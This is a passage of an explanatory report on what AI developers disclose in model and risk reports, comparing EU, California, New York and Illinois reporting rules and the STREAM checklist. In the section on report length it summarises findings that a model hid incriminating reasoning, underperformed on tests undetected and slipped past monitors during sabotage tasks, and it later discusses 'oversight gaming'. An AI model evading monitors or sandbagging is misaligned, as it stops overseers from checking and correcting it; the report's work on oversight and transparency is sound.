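# What AI developers should disclose in public reports on capability evaluations and safety reviews

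## What these reports are

A model report is a public document in which an AI developer describes how it tested a new model for dangerous abilities, what it found, and why it judged the model safe enough to use or release. Anthropic and OpenAI call theirs "system cards". Google uses "model card" for a short factual summary, and put the safety assessment of its Gemini 4 Argon model in a separate, much longer document. These reports cover the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The dangers are severe. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise, or act against the people who run it.

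These documents also cover many other topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has chapters on child safety, political even-handedness, coding benchmarks and the model's own welfare. The chapter comparing the model with the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework takes up about thirty of more than 200 pages. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names, in advance, the levels of dangerous ability that worry it and the safeguards each level requires. The developer applies that policy to a particular model in the model report.

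### Who writes them and who reads them

The developer writes the report and usually runs most of the tests. Anthropic acknowledges this in the Fable 5.1 card, though it also uses outside evaluators and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. This means a company with a financial interest in releasing a model is evaluating it itself. Outsiders can seldom rerun the tests, because some of the most informative ones use versions of the model that the company does not release. They have to judge from the report's description, and if it lacks detail, they have to take the conclusion on trust.

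Some readers get more information than the public does. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025, notes that several developers share details with national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. It argues for fuller public reports so that a wider range of experts could find faults in the methods. Even specialists with extra access can find a report hard to assess. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its reviewers had five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and they still asked the company more than two dozen questions, which are recorded in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Regulators also read these reports, since laws in California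 and the European Union now cover some of this reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) offers a reporting checklist for both the people who write the reports and the people who have to judge them.

Developers make decisions about a model before they publish a report on it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists several that rest on test results: whether the model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each step from sandboxed research to internal use to public release, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back. The model is usually already in use by the time outsiders can read a release report, so their objections mostly affect the next model, unless the developer is willing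 to add safeguards or withdraw access after launch.

### From two pages to three hundred

The name "model card" comes from Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018). *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. Its nine headings cover details such as the model's version and licence, its intended uses, ethical considerations and caveats. The main concern was bias. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after the systems were in use. The central part of the card was therefore a table of performance broken down by group. The paper included example cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

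Developers still publish test results at release, together with the conditions of the test. But Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know how well a model works, and for whom, while a developer testing for dangerous capabilities wants to know how much harm someone could do with a model that works very well. A high score is therefore bad news. A developer that makes little effort in such a test gets a reassuring result, while the same lack of effort on an ordinary benchmark would make its product look weak. This is why much of a modern report concerns elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that the testers used to bring out everything the model could do.

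The documents have grown accordingly. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's model card for that model has 14 pages and the accompanying safety report has 217. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, puts Anthropic's June 2026 card at 319 pages. The documents can also change after publication. Anthropic added a list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, and some of the corrected figures had carried the wrong model's name. Even long reports can be unclear, and Mowshowitz complains that Google's 217 pages often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant.

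### Release reports, risk reports and advance notices

Most of the documents described so far accompany a release and cover one model, sometimes in several configurations. Developers now also publish two other kinds of document to answer different questions.

A risk report appears on a schedule and covers all of a developer's models together. Anthropic tried the format in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which covered the summer of that year, and published a fuller one in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August describes the situation as of 15 July. It is 186 pages long, and reports are due every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic organises much of the report around ways a catastrophe could happen, and for each it sets out claims, mitigations and an overall estimate of risk.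 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), writes that he was sceptical of the format at first but changed his mind because so much of the content was new.

The strongest reason for such a report is that a company can run a risk without releasing anything. The August edition covers "Model 2", an internal system that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic has no plans to release. A developer that published only release reports might never have described it. The two kinds of report also depend on each other. The overall judgement on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers back to the August risk report, so readers need both documents for the full argument.

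The third kind is a notice before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the top level of cyber ability in its safety framework, a view it had come to the night before. It also announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the pause the same day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the rating and explained why the company thought its safeguards were sufficient. The system card followed on 3 September, along with a seven-point summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A notice reaches outsiders while the decision is still open, which a release report seldom does. But the company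 announces its conclusion before most of the evidence, so a notice cannot replace the report.

### The chain from threat to decision

A reader should be able to follow a report's reasoning from the threat model, through the capability threshold, test, determination and safeguards, to the decision to use or release the model.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at computer security, and its staff worry that it could help someone attack a water supply. They begin with a threat model, which describes who could cause what harm, how, and what the model would have to contribute. In theirs, a small criminal gang with ordinary IT skills wants to shut down a town's water pumps and demand a ransom. The gang can already get into the utility's office network, but would need the model to supply the specialist knowledge to get from there to the machines that run the pumps.

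The staff use this threat model to derive a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which their safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Here, the model reaches the threshold if it enables people with ordinary IT training to carry out an attack on industrial machinery that would otherwise need a specialist. A threat model about hostile states would need a different threshold, perhaps one about speed or scale, because states already employ specialists.

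Nobody can test that sentence directly, so the staff build a stand-in. They copy a utility's network in a laboratory and recruit forty IT workers. Twenty work with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no refusal training, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. The other twenty have only a search engine and serve as the baseline. Before the trial, the company writes down an indicative threshold. If half of the people with the model reach the pump controls, the company will take this as a sign, though not proof, that the model has crossed the capability threshold. After two days, eleven of the twenty with the model have reached the controls, compared with two of the twenty without it.

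Eleven is more than half, but the staff still need judgement to make the determination, which is the company's stated decision on whether the model has reached the threshold. The laboratory had no night shift watching for intruders, which made the attack easier than a real one. The two-day limit made it harder, since a real gang would have months. The staff think the time limit matters more, so they determine that the model has reached the threshold. If the framework has named levels, the level for that threshold becomes the model's rating.

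The company then trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a classifier (a separate program that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones). It hires thirty testers to get around both safeguards. Four succeed in the first week. The company closes the gaps they used, and nobody succeeds in the second week. It decides to release the model to the public with these safeguards, and to give a less restricted version to security staff at utilities after checking who they are. The company says in its report that someone may still find another way around the safeguards.

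If a report omits one step of its argument, the argument fails even if the rest is there. Without the search-engine group, eleven out of twenty could mean that the task was easy. Without the threat model, a reader cannot tell why the company recruited IT workers and not schoolchildren or professional hackers. Mowshowitz was uneasy to read in Google's model card that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Readers cannot tell from that line alone what the thresholds were.

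The gang in this example is a human attacker, but the threat may also come from the model. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI separates the risk that criminals might misuse the model from the risk that the model might take harmful actions nobody authorised. To assess the second risk, a developer has to establish what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Anthropic reserves the term "safety evaluation" for tests of tendency, which check whether the model did the right thing with a given input, and distinguishes them from measurements of capability. A good score on one type of test is little indication of how the model will do on the other.

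### The thresholds of three companies

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It has two main levels. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and one rated Critical could open new routes. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

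Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Another threshold covers automated research, including AI research, and applies to a model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams.

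Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses critical capability levels (CCLs), which are points at which a model without added protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat modelling, the CCL assessment, outside testing and a conclusion, in that order, which is close to the order of the invented case.

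These levels are not a sound basis for ranking the companies' models, because the frameworks differ. OpenAI has a formal Critical level for cyber ability, for example, while Anthropic reports its cyber tests in a separate chapter from the evaluations under its scaling policy. The definitions also change. Anthropic's August risk report lists new versions of the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons, among other changes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same month that OpenAI was revising its framework. A rating means little unless the developer also states which version of the framework it applied.

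### Why a high rating can go with a low risk

A capability rating describes what a model could do for someone who had it without protections, while a judgement of risk describes how likely serious harm is with the protections in place, given who has access. The two can differ greatly. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it two days later, reasoning that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but judges the remaining catastrophic risk in that category to be low, though not negligible.

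Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a test of underlying ability covers both. But Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users, so a judgement of risk has to consider each separately.

A developer's risk judgement can also change without a change in capability. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

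Safeguards can also turn out to be missing, which even a thorough capability test would not catch. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from the same risk report. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological-weapons misuse in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on the contractors' conversations until April 2026.

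## What must be published, and when

Developers of the largest AI models face reporting rules from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. The three states require developers to publish a report when they release a model, but the report can be short. The European Union requires a much fuller report, but developers send it to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary. A developer can therefore comply with all four sets of rules without publishing enough for an outsider to check its reasoning.

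### Which developers and which dangers

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text of the state's RAISE Act, uses the same two thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also uses them.

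The three states also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision.

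Under that last condition, the attack in the water-supply example may fall outside the definition, however much damage it does, because the gang directs it. An attack on the same pumps by an unsupervised model could meet the definition. A developer that reported only what the statute requires could therefore leave out much human-directed hacking, even though this is one of the main risks that safety frameworks address.

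The definition also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer relying on this exclusion for a weapons test needs to know what people could have found without the model, which is another reason to include a search-engine group in the trial.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a broad category that includes threats to public health, public security and fundamental rights. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a developer can meet the Act's requirements for such models. The chapter lists offensive cyber abilities as a possible source of risk, whether or not a person directs the attack.

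Signing the Code is optional. Developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. But the Code is the most detailed official description of what a model report should contain, and it is useful even to people who will never deal with a European regulator.

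### California's transparency report

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer, large or small, must include seven pieces of information, none of which shows how dangerous the model is: the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

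Only large developers have to provide the further items that cover safety. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model. A developer can put all of this in a system card rather than a separate document.

The requirement to "summarise" is weak because the statute does not specify how long or detailed a summary must be, and does not require test scores, baselines or a description of the elicitation. A few honest paragraphs could probably satisfy it. The statute encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures, but does not oblige them to.

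The definition of "deploy" limits the duty further. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a transparency report on it. Anthropic's public account of Model 2, the unreleased system in its August risk report, went beyond what this part of SB 53 requires.

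A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. The office must restrict access to them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. If a company never releases a model or volunteers a report on it, a few officials at the office may be the only outsiders who learn of the assessment.

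SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must also not misstate how they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake in a test is therefore unlikely to be a violation, but a company would find it much harder to defend saying that safeguards were in place when it knew they were switched off.

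Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and far less for the leading laboratories. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. The money alone is unlikely to change what a company publishes, though the prospect of a public lawsuit over a misleading safety claim may matter more.

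### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same items in a transparency report as California does, so one document can serve both states.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in supervision. New York assigns this to an office within its Department of Financial Services, and the office can make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to choose a reasonable schedule and give written notice. New York also requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic on the statute's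 list, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in New York that names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people the state can contact. The statement contains no safety findings. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands, and they share the cost of running the state office. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which is higher than in California for repeat offenders.

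Illinois's law, passed in July 2026, follows the same pattern but adds two requirements that bear on the report. The safety summaries must be in a machine-readable format, so that software can extract and compare companies' claims. And from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires such audits.

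The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on frameworks and reports, which is different from checking that the model is safe. An auditor could find that a company faithfully followed a weak framework. But if a company wrote that it had run a set of tests before release and had not, an auditor with access to the unredacted material would have a fair chance of noticing. The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

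In Illinois, fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for repeat violations, and only the Attorney General can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Europe's fuller report

A developer that follows the EU Code writes a "Safety and Security Model Report" before it puts a model on the European market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It sets out nearly all of the developer's reasoning, from the threats it considered to the decision it reached.

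The developer first describes the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, how it trained the model, and how people use the model or will use it, including any use in building or evaluating other models. The developer also lists the versions it offers or uses and explains how their safeguards and risks differ. A reader would learn here how Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, differ. The AI Office also receives the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation) and a statement of how the developer intends the model to behave.

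The developer then has to justify its decision to go ahead by explaining in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and how much safety margin remains. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail and describe how it made the decision.

The Code requires far more evidence than the state laws do. Developers must report all test results relevant to understanding the risks, along with how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these apply. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Finally, they must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model, which separates the judgement of risk from the capability rating.

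Random samples are a particularly good idea because a developer that picks its own examples can choose flattering ones. Samples also help because readers cannot tell from a score whether the model failed because the task was hard or because a tool was broken. Five samples are too few to settle these questions, but the AI Office can ask for more.

Some of the remaining material would be awkward to publish because it would be useful to competitors or thieves. The developer describes the techniques it plans to use over the next six months to develop the model further, and how it expects later versions to differ. It also reports its security measures and tells the AI Office about anything that materially changes the wider risk picture, such as a new architecture that uses computing power much more efficiently.

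This is a reasonable case for two versions, but the public one can contain very little. The developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. The developer need not publish a summary if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model under the Code's criteria.

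The full report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith, but the developer must still send an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for going ahead and any changes in the wider risks. This is sensible because the regulator gets the main argument first and the supporting detail later.

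The AI Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can demand information, require access to a model and order a recall. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than any penalty in the state laws.

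### The rules side by side

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | AI Act rules from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety content of the release report | Model description, justification, risk analysis, test methods and results, samples, safeguards | Summaries of risk assessments, results, outside evaluators' involvement and steps under the framework | Same as California | Same as California, in machine-readable form |
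| Who receives it | AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public | Public | Public |
| Deadline | By market release; full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office agrees | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Confidential reports on internal use | Part of the Model Report where relevant | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another agreed schedule, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule, to the state emergency-management agency |
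| Duty to update the report | When the justification weakens materially; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New report for a substantially modified model | Same as California | Same as California |
| Changes to the safety framework | To the AI Office within five business days, with a change log | Publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California |
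| Reporting serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit of compliance | No equivalent duty | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three states also require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

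### A release under these rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has chosen to follow the Code and releases a model in California, New York and the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. It must approve its safety framework by 15 February, because the Code requires this at least two weeks before release. On 1 March it publishes a system card with the summaries that the two states require, and sends the full Model Report to the AI Office. With the office's consent, it can instead send an interim report that day and the full one by 22 March.

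In May the company's engineers give the model more training, which makes it much better at computer security. Under the Code, the company must repeat the full risk assessment and finish updating its report before users get the new version. In California and New York, the company's obligations depend on whether the model counts as "substantially modified". The company must explain in its own framework how it decides this, so a loosely written framework leaves it considerable freedom to treat a large improvement as minor.

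If somebody steals the model's weights in June and nobody is hurt, the Code gives the company five days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report. The theft would not by itself be a "critical safety incident" in any of the three states, because the statutes cover stolen weights only when death or bodily injury results. This seems a serious omission, because a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards, and the state would ideally hear about the theft before anyone is injured.

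The company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable on the market. If it has sent none since the May update, the next one is due by November. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The Code also exempts a model that counts as similarly safe or safer on every risk. Throughout the year, the company sends the two states its confidential summaries about internal use.

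A developer would do better to write the European report first and cut it down than to write four separate documents. Every version would then give the same argument for release, and the public one would omit only what the company had a reason to withhold. Staff who begin with the California list may find they never recorded the elicitation methods or kept the samples that the European regulator expects.

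### When a company's promise becomes a legal duty

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but SB 53 now requires large developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own rules, even if the statute never mentions the test or safeguard in question. New York and Illinois have copied the compliance requirement.

The duty to follow a published framework also applies to promises about publication. If the schedule for Anthropic's risk reports is part of its published framework, missing it could violate California's SB 53, although the law never mentions risk reports. A promise made elsewhere has less force. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it plans to share more about its evaluations, monitoring and deployment practices, but it gives no date, and a statement in a system card is not obviously part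 of the framework the company must follow.

As a side effect, the clause exposes companies that make specific promises to more risk than companies that make vague ones, which is the opposite of what a regulator should want. If a company promises to publish the results of five named tests within a week of release, everyone can tell if it breaks that promise, but a promise to "share appropriate information" is almost impossible to break. The states limit this problem somewhat by listing ten topics that a framework must cover, from capability thresholds to internal use, but a company can still address all ten in vague terms.

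Companies may also change their promises. A large developer in California must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define a good justification, so a company can lawfully weaken its framework if it explains why. Under the EU Code, the framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art", and each update needs a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why.

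OpenAI will be a test of these rules. It was revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but in the Astra card the following month it still rates the model Critical under that framework, and none of the card's dated updates through 29 September mentions a replacement. For now, readers should judge Astra against the existing framework. When a revised one appears, OpenAI will have to justify any material change publicly, and it will be useful to compare the two texts clause by clause to see whether any duty to test or publish has disappeared.

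### Why length is a poor guide

Length is a poor basis for judging a report. Astra, the model with the Critical rating, has a much shorter report than Anthropic's June card, which is 319 pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents 28 model reports as trading cards for comparison, lists Astra's report at 28,000 words, or 56 to 70 pages of plain text at 400 to 500 words a page.

Page counts are a weak basis for comparing these documents, because OpenAI publishes the Astra card as a web page, while a PDF grows with every chart and wide margin. The documents also cover different things. The early chapters of the Astra card include tests on self-harm conversations, protections for teenagers, unsafe images, and attempts to hide instructions in web pages that the model reads. These tests belong in a system card, but they explain little about why OpenAI considers a Critical cyber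 model safe to release.

A card can also get longer after release without any new evidence about the model in its title. In September OpenAI added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Counting the reports is also tricky, since Free Systems has separate cards for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic covered in one document.

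Some of the most valuable passages are only a few paragraphs long. For example, in the Astra card's opening summary, OpenAI reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

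That is bad news for the company, and it is stated near the top with the conditions under which it was true. It is more useful than another fifty pages of tests on which the model did well. It is also the kind of information the Code calls for, since the Code's examples of changes the AI Office needs to know about include a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

Checking each capability threshold for the four items in the California list is a better test of a report than counting its pages. The report should state what the developer assessed, what the result was, whether outsiders took part, and what the framework then required the company to do. If it omits one of these for a threshold that matters, it is incomplete regardless of length.

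### Correcting a report after publication

The three state laws require a developer to publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model. They do not separately require it to correct an old report, even if the report contains mistakes or the evidence has changed since release, and they set no deadline for corrections. A developer that finds a serious error and does not correct it may find it harder to claim good faith later, but this is an inference from the rule on misleading statements.

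Under the European Commission's Code, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. This can happen because the model has gained new tools, people have begun using it differently, there has been a serious incident or near miss, or someone has found a flaw in the tests. Unless the developer is deliberately changing the model, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. It must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of finishing it. The new version must include a log of what changed and why, a version number and a date.

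OpenAI, for example, put a change log at the top of its public Astra card, and the log had six entries by the end of September 2026.

The most straightforward correction came on 22 September, when OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores in the main text because it had misconfigured the runs. HealthBench tests how well a model handles health questions. The log entry includes the test, the model and the cause, but not the old and new scores, which would have taken one more line. Without them, someone who had quoted the original figure cannot tell from the entry whether the error was trivial.

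Two entries from 9 September are about interpretation. In the chapter on alignment, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training the model, which matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and badly elsewhere. The company also expanded its discussion of the work's limits, stressing that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Such changes can make a careful reader less confident in the results even if every score stays the same.

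The other entry that day concerned "metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI clarified that it measured only what the model wrote in its reasoning. It also explained that "oversight gaming" is the worse case, in which the model acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines the test's meaning. It added examples and removed a chart comparing the measurements because the chart had caused confusion.

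A company can reasonably remove a confusing chart, but deletion is riskier than other corrections because anyone who relied on the chart then has to find an old copy of the page to see what it showed. A company that withdraws evidence should keep the earlier version available and link to it from the log. This also helps protect the company from suspicion that it removed the evidence to hide something.

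OpenAI handled another change better. By 22 September it had newer versions of some of its alignment tests, so it put Astra's results on them in the appendix and added a note in the main text. Readers can still see the results it reported at launch and compare them with the later ones. If a developer overwrites the old numbers, outsiders can't judge whether the original decision was reasonable given the evidence the developer had at the time.

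Two reports can give different scores for the same model without either being wrong. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and may not match the figures it published at release. A reader who finds two different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol should check whether the model version and the test were the same before calling either score a mistake.

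The Astra log has dates but no version numbers, so two people discussing "the Astra system card" may have read different texts. Numbering the versions would fix that. It would also help if each entry stated whether the change affects any determination or safeguard, so readers don't have to guess. A wrong HealthBench score almost certainly doesn't affect Astra's Critical rating, but the same misconfiguration in a cyber test might.

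## Reporting a capability test

Developers usually report a capability test as a score and a short description. The score means little without facts that only the testers know, such as who wrote the questions, which version of the model answered them and how hard the testers tried to get good answers from it. STREAM, a 2025 checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 criteria for reporting these facts in tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Most of the criteria apply to individual tests, in five categories: relevance to a threat, construction and grading, elicitation, performance, and baselines. A sixth category covers the conclusions the developer draws from all its tests together.

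### How STREAM works

STREAM is based on an older checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, wrote for analysing reports of weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately to address gaps they had noticed in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also scored two real reports with a near-final version, and the team clarified STREAM's wording in response.

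Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. The description of a test gets 1 point if it meets the minimum and all or most of the fuller requirement, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 if it doesn't meet the minimum. For example, a developer must always state how many questions the model answered. If the developer used 100 questions from a longer test, it must also state the length of the full test and explain how it chose the 100. A developer that reports only that the model answered 100 questions gets 0.5.

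Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so a single test normally has to meet at most 23. For instance, a test has either human graders or an automated one, and a report either compares the model with people or explains why it doesn't. The information must also appear in the model report itself, because readers shouldn't have to gather the evidence from several papers. If a test's designers have published expert scores, the developer gets credit for them only if its report repeats them.

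McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it gets full marks on every criterion. Total scores can mislead, though, because every criterion carries the same weight. Failing to explain which threat a test relates to is a much worse omission than leaving out how the developer recruited the graders.

STREAM also grades only the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could get full marks for an honest account of a bad test, such as ten trivia questions with mistakes in the answer key, and almost none for describing an excellent test in one line. A high mark means that outsiders have enough information to find the test's flaws. It is not evidence that the model is safe.

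The first version is for question-and-answer tests and does not fully cover red-teaming, or trials such as the one in the water-supply example, where people attempt a task with and without the model. Most of the criteria make sense for those too, but a trial raises further questions, such as whether participants resemble the attackers in the threat model and whether a few days is long enough for them to learn anything.

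### Relevance to a threat

Suppose a developer worries that someone with an undergraduate biology degree could use its model to grow a known virus as a weapon. Its staff think most such people would fail because their experiments would go wrong and they couldn't work out why. The staff write 100 questions, each describing a failed laboratory procedure, and the model has to explain the fault.

The report should name the kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the ability that the test measures, and explain where the questions are a fair stand-in for that ability and where they are not. In this test, each question clearly describes the failure, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not notice the detail that matters. If the report states only that the model did poorly on "a virology test", readers may feel reassured about a danger that the test did not measure. A high score on textbook facts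 may also alarm them needlessly, because it may have little to do with making a weapon.

The developer should also state how much can be concluded from the score, including what score, if any, would rule the dangerous ability in or out. If the test hardly affected the developer's decision, a sentence saying so is enough.

STREAM also requires at least one sample question with an answer, and full marks require a note on whether the sample is typical in difficulty and relevance. A sample is often the quickest way for a specialist to see what a test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" without showing any of them. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti compared three companies' reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and point out that readers could not tell whether the model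 had to retrieve facts or to reason and plan. A sample question can show this even if the developer blacks out the pathogen's name and the dangerous steps. Without a note on whether the sample is typical, one unusually hard example would make the whole test look more demanding than it was.

### Construction and grading

A score is less reliable when the test has few questions. On a test of 33, each question is worth about three percentage points. The score also depends on how the developer chose the questions. If the staff wrote 300 and used the hardest 100, a model that scored 50% would have scored higher on a random 100.

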